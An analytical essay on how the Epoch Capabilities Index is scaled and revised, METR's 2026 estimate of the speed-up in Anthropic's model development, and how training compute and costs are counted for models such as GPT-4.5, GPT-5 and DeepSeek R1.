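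For the published index, Epoch AI sets that same Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If $C$ is a model's capability on the raw scale, its published score is

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Suppose Sonnet is at 0 on the raw scale, GPT-5 at 2.0 and a third model at 3.0. The third model's ECI is 160. If new results raise GPT-5 to 2.2, the third model's ECI drops to 157.3, even though its raw score hasn't changed. The ECI of a model at −2.0 rises from 110 to 111.8. All differences between ECI scores shrink by a factor of 1.1, so a trend of 14 points a year becomes 12.7. The ratio between two trends stays the same, which is why Epoch AI calls absolute slopes meaningless and treats only relative changes in slope as evidence of faster or slower progress.

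The second anchor has changed. Epoch AI gave it as GPT-5 at medium effort in a comment on its launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scores in the autumn edition match this, with GPT-5 at exactly 150.00 at medium effort and 149.63 at high. The anchor now combines GPT-5's best results on each benchmark. High effort had beaten medium on both mathematics tests in the autumn edition, by 91% to 87% and by 27% to 25%, so the combined GPT-5 is probably a little stronger than the old anchor. That change alone would have lowered the scores of other models above 130. Most of them rose instead, so other revisions must have had a larger effect.

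Fixing the anchors also removes their uncertainty, so GPT-5 has no interval in the table. Every other interval shows the uncertainty in a model's position relative to the two anchors. In September 2026 the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored more than 12 points higher.

A revision can therefore determine whether a model passes a fixed threshold on this scale. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach an ECI of 160 by March 2027. The best Chinese model in the September table, Kimi K3, had 157.3. A revision like the one in the example could decide the outcome without any new model. Asking whether a Chinese model will match Claude Fable 5 in the same edition of the index would avoid this problem.

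According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page of notes on the index, Anthropic keeps an internal version that relies mostly on private benchmarks, and its scores are on yet another scale.

### Scores that changed after publication

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. The table compares the best setting's score in the autumn edition with the single score in the later edition.

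| Model | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 146.2 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 |

Epoch AI can also revise a score within months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported that score as a record in spring 2026, and by September Epoch AI had raised it to 161.7.

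These changes affect the apparent pace of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 233 days after o1. In the autumn edition, GPT-5 scored 9.2 points higher than o1, a rate of 14.4 points a year. In the later edition, the gap is 7.3 points and the rate is 11.5, a fifth lower. Mixing editions can also exaggerate growth. The gain from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro is 19.0 points in the September edition, but 20.9 if measured from o1's older score.

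The remedy is to take every point from one edition, which Epoch AI can always recalculate from stored results.

Stored results don't help if the benchmark itself had errors. Epoch AI's page on the included benchmarks lists error rates for the first version of FrontierMath: 43% in the three easier tiers and 40% in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that solving every valid problem counts as 100%. With 43% of the problems flawed, GPT-5's score at high effort rises from 27% to 47%. The rescaling assumes that models never got credit for a flawed problem.

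If a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the score from the corrected version. This avoids counting largely the same problems twice, but it leaves no model in the fit with scores on both versions. The fit can therefore connect the two versions only through other benchmarks that models from both groups have in common.

### METR's results as an input

METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks, so the ECI and METR's chart are not independent measurements, although they seem to confirm each other. Epoch AI found that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, close to the 131 days METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2023.

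The close match is partly luck, since the 14-point figure covers only the period from September 2024, and METR's estimate for models since the start of 2024 was 89 days. It is also partly circular, because the conversion of 5 points per doubling came from comparing the two measures. Ho and colleagues made such a comparison by fitting a line to about 60% of the models that had both scores and testing it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

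METR's results are one benchmark out of 59, so they probably have little influence on the index, and a fit without them would show how much. But removing them would not make the two trends fully independent, because both cover many of the same models and include software tasks that developers train their models to do. If that training raises benchmark scores more than it raises useful ability, both trends will be too steep.

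### Reasoning models and the change in slope

The frontier of the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, which are reasoning models like o3. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that did so, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

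GPT-6 Astra came out after Epoch AI had fitted these lines. In mid-September it led the index with a score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning line predicted 165.3 for the week of GPT-6 Astra's release.

Whether the two groups belong on one line depends on the unit of comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could belong to either, because customers can turn its extended thinking on or off. In the autumn edition, the same snapshot scored 138.1 with thinking off and 142.5 with it on. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 133.6, so a chart with one score per model shows a rise of 8.9 points in eleven months. About half of that rise remains with thinking turned off, and the rest comes from letting the model compute longer before it answers.

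That second half is real progress for someone who wants to know what the best available system can do, so one line through both groups is reasonable. A line fitted to all 23 record-holders rises by about 14 points a year, as fast as the reasoning line alone, because it also spans the gap between the two groups. Someone who wants to know how much better models have become with a fixed amount of computation per answer needs separate lines. Even the reasoning line doesn't hold computation constant, because five of its 13 models are Pro versions, which OpenAI sells as more powerful and more expensive alternatives. These have little effect on the overall slope, since the line begins and ends with other models, o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.

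Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. The non-reasoning line therefore ends in February 2025 by definition, but developers kept releasing non-reasoning models. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day, Instruct, which scored 139.0, and Thinking, which scored 144.8. Epoch AI's rule puts both in the reasoning group. The Instruct version scored about a point above the non-reasoning line extended to that date, so it gives no sign that progress in non-reasoning models had stopped.

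The low rate of 6 points a year also depends heavily on GPT-4. No model in the table beat GPT-4's score until Claude 3 Opus did, almost a year later, by 0.3 points. Without GPT-4, a line through the remaining nine non-reasoning record-holders, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, rises by about 11 points a year.

Leaving out GPT-4 would be a questionable way to measure the whole period, because a year did pass without a new record. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval from 121 to 130, and the steeper line suggests that progress in non-reasoning models had already sped up before the first reasoning models appeared. The contrast between 14 and 6 is correct for the periods Epoch AI chose, but it overstates how much the pace changed in September 2024. Reasoning models did bring an immediate jump, since their line starts almost 5 points above the other one.

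Epoch AI has other evidence for a change of pace. In April 2026 it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and concluded that reasoning models were driving it. The more benchmarks and models these measures share, the less they support one another, as with METR's horizons.

### One number for several abilities

A more basic objection is that one number can't represent a model's several abilities. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, their order on a single scale depends on how many tests of each kind the index contains. Ho and colleagues concede that the assumption of a single capability is false. They adopted it because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it would work at all.

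The single number predicts scores fairly well. It explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues took this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise their models for different things.

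The index can seriously underrate a specialised model. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 95.6. LLaMA-7B, a general model from nine months earlier with about a fifth as many weights, scores slightly higher.

Epoch AI has responded with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does as well on mathematics tests as a model with a general ECI of 160 would be expected to. In September 2026 Astra, the leader on the general index, scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

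These indexes resolve the objection for someone choosing between models, but they are less useful for comparing progress across fields. Epoch AI scales each one to the level of the general index, so a higher average score in mathematics would not mean that AI is better at mathematics than at programming. A model also needs results on only two benchmarks from a field to get a score, so chance can affect the score more.

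Scores on the single scale are also hard to compare over time because the tests that determine them change. Many of the results for 2023 models come from old tests of reading, common sense and school mathematics, while results for the latest models come increasingly from long programming tasks and work on a computer. Models that took both kinds of test connect the two ends of the scale, and the connection is sound as long as the same ability drives both sets of scores. To the extent that it doesn't, a rise from 110 to 120 reflects a different kind of improvement than a rise from 150 to 160.

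## Anthropic's unreleased models and the measured speed-up of 2026

Epoch AI can score a model only once outsiders can test it or its developer publishes results. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that also covers unreleased models. Using the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year of progress equals about 23 months at the earlier pace, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

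METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to METR's list in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, they saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. It also had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

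A later agreement has different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a 15 October agreement that lets six METR employees work with Anthropic's hardware and internal tools, and lets METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

Taking all the evidence into account, including the redacted evidence, METR believes that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

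### Which models the estimates include

A month earlier, Anthropic had given a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that reports its tests of the model. Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model that Anthropic released on 7 October, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Haiku 5.5」発表 API料金最大90％減、性能も向上* (2026). The 1.7 describes the trend across Anthropic's models, not Haiku itself. METR explained that its figure is higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released.

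The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent unreleased Anthropic models by the codenames in METR's report. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. It had therefore finished training at least two of the three before the Haiku card came out. METR also lists a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

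| Estimate | Published | Models and evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | October 2026 | Without the newer unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR, from the AECI | November 2026 | With the newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | November 2026 | Also interviews, surveys and redacted data | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

According to METR's explanation, the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 reflects a change in the set of models rather than further acceleration within a month. In its review, METR also calculated a slightly higher speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2.

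### Release dates and development dates

A chart could use any of several dates for each model. The date training ended suits measuring how fast a company's research is advancing. The date staff first used the model matters more for measuring how soon it could help with further research, and the release date is the right one for measuring what the public can use.

If every model is released three months after its training ends, a chart by release date has the same slope as a chart by end of training, but a speed-up that begins in October appears in January. The slopes differ when the delay changes. Suppose a company improves its models at a steady pace but cuts the delay from six months to two over a year. The first model released that year finished training six months before the year began, and the last finished two months before the year ended. Twelve months of releases therefore cover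 sixteen months of development, which makes progress look a third faster than it was.

In general, if $T$ is the time between the first and last release, $d_1$ the delay for the first model and $d_2$ the delay for the last, steady progress appears faster by a factor of

$$\frac{T + d_1 - d_2}{T}$$

Here the measured speed-up is (12 + 6 − 2)/12, or 1.33. If the delay had grown from two months to six, the same steady progress would have looked a third slower.

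Anthropic's delay between finishing training and releasing a model varies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the model a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a publication date of 1 September. Training cannot have ended before the cutoff, so the delay was at most three months. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, more than three months later. A chart of releases up to then would not have shown whatever Anthropic gained with Model 2.

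However, changing delays are unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. The delay would have had to shrink by more than eight months over a year to make steady progress look 1.7 times as fast. Since the delay for Fable 5.1 was up to three months, models released in autumn 2025 would have had to wait between eight and eleven months, and nothing in Anthropic's record suggests that they did.

The release date also doesn't show which version of a model the company tested. Anthropic takes snapshots during training, and the Fable 5.1 card reports results for the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. A company may score an internal model before finishing the last rounds of post-training. If those rounds would have improved the model, the most recent scores in a series of internal models are too low.

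### Unreleased models at one end of the line

A chart that dates released models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training makes progress look faster where the unreleased models begin, because the delay between training and release drops out there. Suppose a company's models gain one point for every month of development, and its released models come out three months after training ends. A model that finished training in month 0 scores 100 and appears on the chart in month 3. An unreleased model that finished in month 15 scores 115 and appears in month 15. The line between them rises 15 points in 12 months, a quarter faster than the company actually progressed.

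This distortion is possible in METR's series because three of its unreleased models are at the recent end and one is from 2022, while Anthropic had released the models in between. The Indian Express gives completion dates for the three recent models but doesn't report whether METR dates the released ones the same way. If METR does, the series avoids the distortion, but if it uses release dates for them, the formula gives an idea of how large the distortion could be.

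With a constant delay of three months and a comparison over twelve months, METR's 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5, the bottom of its interval. A six-week delay would be enough to turn 1.7 into 1.9. These figures use only the first and last points, and a line fitted to all the models would usually move less. The 2022 model would distort the result in the same direction if METR included it in the earlier trend, because an early date at that end flattens the old slope.

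This mixture can explain only part of the result. The Haiku card's figure of 1.7 excludes the three recent models, so most of the measured speed-up remains without them. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and without certain models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a factor of about two. The cleanest check would be to date every model, including those from 2024, by the end of its training and refit the line.

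This would require only a record of when the retired models of 2024 finished training, not rescoring them. METR was better placed to do this than anyone working from public release dates, because it had access to Anthropic's internal history.

### Why the AECI is a different scale from Epoch AI's index

Anthropic had to clarify the name of its index within a day of publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The changelog records a revision on 8 April 2026 to distinguish the company's "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard.

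The two indexes use the same kind of statistical model, but Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic combines these data with Epoch AI's, but few results connect the two datasets. A point on the AECI may therefore differ in size from a point on the public index.

A chart that used Epoch AI's scores for released models and Anthropic's for unreleased ones would mix two scales as well as two kinds of date. The two scales can give similar scores. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 on the AECI, and Fable 5's score on Epoch AI's public index is only slightly above 162. But Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier leading models, while outside estimates cited in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of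 an AI acceleration?* placed the same model on trend on the public index.

A ratio of two slopes, such as 1.9, is the same on any scale but still depends on the benchmarks. If Anthropic's tests contain more long programming tasks than Epoch AI's, and models improved fastest on those tasks, the ratio will be higher on the AECI.

### What the public index shows for the same period

Epoch AI's published scores can be used to roughly compare Claude models with the overall frontier. Claude 3 Opus came out at the start of METR's baseline period, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, just before the change METR found.

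| First and last model | Rise in ECI points | Months between releases | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 | 19 | About 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 | 11 | About 18.5 |
| GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 13 | About 15 |

On these figures, released Claude models improved about 1.4 times as fast in the later period. The estimate is fragile because the scores for Fable 5.1 and Astra come from a slightly later edition of the index than the others, and because the ratio would be about 1.7 if the second period ended with Claude Fable 5, from June. Still, it is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tried to check that finding against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but, Rodriguez reports, came away convinced.

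The overall frontier shows no comparable change. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose at about 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. Anthropic's best model was about three points behind GPT-5 in autumn 2025, and the company later took the lead for a time, so part of its faster progress on this index was catching up. According to Rodriguez, the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with its rivals' instead of with its own past. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic was catching up or had tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had.

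METR's factor of two therefore measures progress at one company, not AI progress in general. The public frontier doesn't rule out a wider speed-up, because it leaves out unreleased models at every company.

Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, which it linked to reasoning models. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the arrival of reasoning models, so its "earlier rate" is an average over a period in which the pace may already have changed.

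### A steeper line or a single jump

Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line before a chosen break and another after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. In April, the result depended heavily on the choice of break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break to Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months later, raised the factor to 4.28. The higher factor was mostly due to one model, Mythos Preview, which scored far above its predecessor and was only two months newer.

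The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one model, Mythos, also explains much of METR's result. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and Ord points out that such runs usually bring a one-time gain. After allowing for that gain, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4.

Anthropic's figures make that number plausible. The trend line through its earlier leading models rose by 13.6 points a year, so growth at 1.9 times that rate would add about 26 points a year. If 5.8 of those points were a one-time gain from the size of Mythos, the remaining 20 would be growth at 1.5 times the old rate.

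The first models after Mythos Preview seemed to support the idea of a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old line. But Opus 5 later reached the new one, at half the price of Fable 5, which is hard to explain by the size of one training run. (Price is only a rough guide to how much computation went into a model.)

The unreleased models matter most for this question. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise kept its earlier pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out because their scores keep rising at the faster rate. Those scores don't rule out Ord's reading, in which progress jumped and its pace also increased, but by a smaller amount. Since there are only three new points from about four months, the choice between Mowshowitz's reading and Ord's depends heavily on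 the accuracy and dates of those points.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index was only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the factor of two more seriously. This is a fair answer to the claim that METR relied on one line of test scores, but it does not help outsiders test Ord's alternative.

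### METR's cautions and the redacted evidence

METR lists reasons why it may have overestimated the speed-up. The AECI consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and models may have improved faster at these than at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than measured, the speed-up would drop from a factor of 1.9 to 1.5.

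The error could also be in the other direction. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and cases in which growth on the AECI had understated growth in real-world impact. In mathematics, too, scores may understate achievements. METR notes that models' mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

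According to the same summary, METR's team has considerable uncertainty and disagreement, but most of those who worked on the project now believe the speed-up is about a factor of two. Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read ambiguous evidence as confirming what they already believed.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

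Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the measured speed-up and takes it as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. The second claim is about how the pace will change in future, which a single ratio between two periods cannot measure.

The exact value of the ratio matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that the public risk report of August understated the acceleration. METR's estimate from the private data was 1.97, just under the threshold, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. Adding three models also moved the estimate by far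 more than the 0.03 that separates it from 2. Anthropic has since stated in its stock-market listing filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

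## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: which computation belongs to a model

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Checking such a claim requires a rule for which computation belongs to which model, and the rule can determine whether training compute rose or fell, as it does with GPT-5. Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But in September 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out that February.

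Epoch AI attributes this to post-training becoming more productive. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match the performance that used to take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and data to put the savings into more post-training, partly because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding.

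Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, but its article gives no FLOP figure for either model. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

GPT-4.5's own training compute is uncertain by a factor of several. Epoch AI earlier listed it at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, inferring it from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, four times the benchmark-based figure. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that no single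 cluster had enough compute for the run, which also suggests that it was very large.

Inferring compute from scores could not have revealed a drop at GPT-5, because a model that scores higher gets a higher compute estimate. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models.

Epoch AI compared pretraining and post-training together, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* presents the finding as one about pretraining.

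### What a compute figure can include

The *final training run* is the pretraining and post-training that produced the released weights. A wider count could also include the computation used to generate the training data or to train a *teacher model*, whose answers another model learns to imitate (*distillation*). A still wider count includes failed runs and experiments.

For pretraining, the usual estimate of the number of operations $C$ is

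$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) and $D$ the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the 6. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. If the developer goes through the same data several times, each pass counts towards $D$.

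For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ should count only the active weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with the active weights and 18 times as much with all of them.

Epoch AI's other main method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by *utilisation*, the share of that speed that the run achieves, which is typically 30 to 50% for large runs. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At their peak 16-bit speed and 30 to 50% utilisation, that gives $2.8$ to $4.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The formula's result falls within this range.

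The table shows which computation each count covers.

| Computation | In $6ND$ for the pretraining data? | In Epoch AI's training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No, unless $D$ includes its tokens | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Reused base model | No, unless $D$ includes its tokens | Yes |
| Generating training data | No | Open question |
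| Training the teacher model | No | Open question |
| Failed runs and experiments | No | No |

Adding the tokens from reinforcement learning to $D$ only partly corrects the formula, which counts the $6N$ operations per token for training but not the $2N$ per token for generating the answers. If the developer trains on every answer the model generates, the total is $8N$ per token, a third more than the formula gives. If it trains on only one answer in four, the total is $14N$ per token trained on.

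Including the computation of teacher models can make a much larger difference. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which takes $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A teacher with 500 billion weights generated a tenth of those tokens, which took $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly as much as training the small model. If the teacher was also trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the small model's total would be about 27 times the computation of its own training run. If the same teacher helped to train ten models, adding up their totals would count the teacher's training ten times.

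Epoch AI asks whether such a teacher should count but does not answer. Companies rarely disclose enough to apply either answer. One exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model.

### Counting a base model once, twice or not at all

Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train a base model and $1 \times 10^{25}$ to post-train it into model A. The developer then uses $4 \times 10^{25}$ on different post-training of the same base to make model B.

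| What counts, in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP | Model A | Model B | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything behind the weights, including the base | 6 | 9 | Up 50% | 15 |
| New work for each release | 6 | 4 | Down 33% | 10 |
| Post-training only | 1 | 4 | Up 300% | 5 |

All three rows correctly describe the same two models. A chart of compute per model could show a rise or a fall depending on the row used, and someone who wanted to argue that reinforcement learning was growing explosively could use the last row. Adding up the inclusive figures causes a different error. It counts the base twice and gives 15 units, when the developer used 10.

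Epoch AI's database uses the inclusive definition. Its training-compute field covers pretraining and fine-tuning, including the compute used to train any pretrained base model. Readers can separate fine-tuning compute from the total only when the database lists it in its own field, which it doesn't do for most models with a known base. According to the Epoch AI page that defines the fields, the database names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 models and gives fine-tuning compute for only 260.

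The database treats training time differently. That field covers every phase of a model's own training but excludes the time spent training any previously published model it was built on. Each definition is reasonable, but for such a model, dividing compute by time combines figures that cover different amounts of training.

Suppose the developer in the example had published its base model, used the same chips throughout and completed 0.05 units of compute a day. Model B's entry would show 9 units of compute and the 80 days its post-training took, which implies 0.11 units a day, 2.25 times the real speed. Anyone who used the two fields to estimate the size of the cluster would conclude that the developer had more than doubled it. Estimates of energy use would be too low, because multiplying the database's figure for power by training time leaves out the energy that went into model B's base.

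### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed costs for V3 and for R1, a reasoning model that starts from V3's base. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 147,000 for R1. DeepSeek converts both to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
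| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero, a separate reasoning model | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |

DeepSeek said that V3's total of $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The total also depends on an assumed price per chip-hour. At $1.50 to $3, a range Epoch AI uses for such estimates, the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

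The $294,000 for R1 covers the last three rows of the table. It excludes the base model and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a model of 30 billion weights. Including the base model, the total is $5.86 million, 20 times as much. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million.

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* instead compared the $294,000 with the much higher figures for US companies. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. That is at least 340 times $294,000 and at least 17 times $5.86 million. Even the second comparison is uneven, because Altman did not say what his figure included.

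TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports the $294,000 alongside a run of 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that run cost about $82,000. Most of the remaining $212,000 went to R1-Zero.

R1 also shows how large the error can be when inclusive compute is combined with separate training time. Dividing the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of V3's pretraining by R1's 80 hours and 512 chips gives a speed per chip more than 20 times the 16-bit peak of an H800. A careful reader would notice that this is impossible, but an error by a factor of two, as in the example of model B, would look plausible.

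During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours for that stage are far too few to include the teacher's training. If the teacher started from V3's base, as the published R1 did, V3's total would count its own pretraining twice if it included the training of every teacher and that teacher's base.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published a similarly incomplete cost. The table of training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. Before that, MiniMax had continued pretraining an existing model on 7.5 trillion more tokens. With M1's 46 billion active weights, the formula puts this extra pretraining at about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Even at 20% utilisation, the reinforcement learning would have used less than a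 tenth of that.

### How much goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes 9.6% of that, or about $480 million, to the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $480 million, since the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price gives a cost of about $390 million for that model.

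Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises the finding by saying that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. This is slightly loose, because the other 90% of R&D spending also paid for generating training data and training models that OpenAI did not release. That 90% was still about two thirds of the company's total compute spending, which included another $1.8 billion for running models for customers.

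The estimate relies on press reports about investor documents, with projections for the last months of 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI had used four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs would still be small, at about 7%.

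Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending before going public. Final runs made up 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model Hailuo 02, and would be about 12% without the Hailuo models. In all three cases, Denain and Wu counted a base model only once when the company also released a fine-tuned version.

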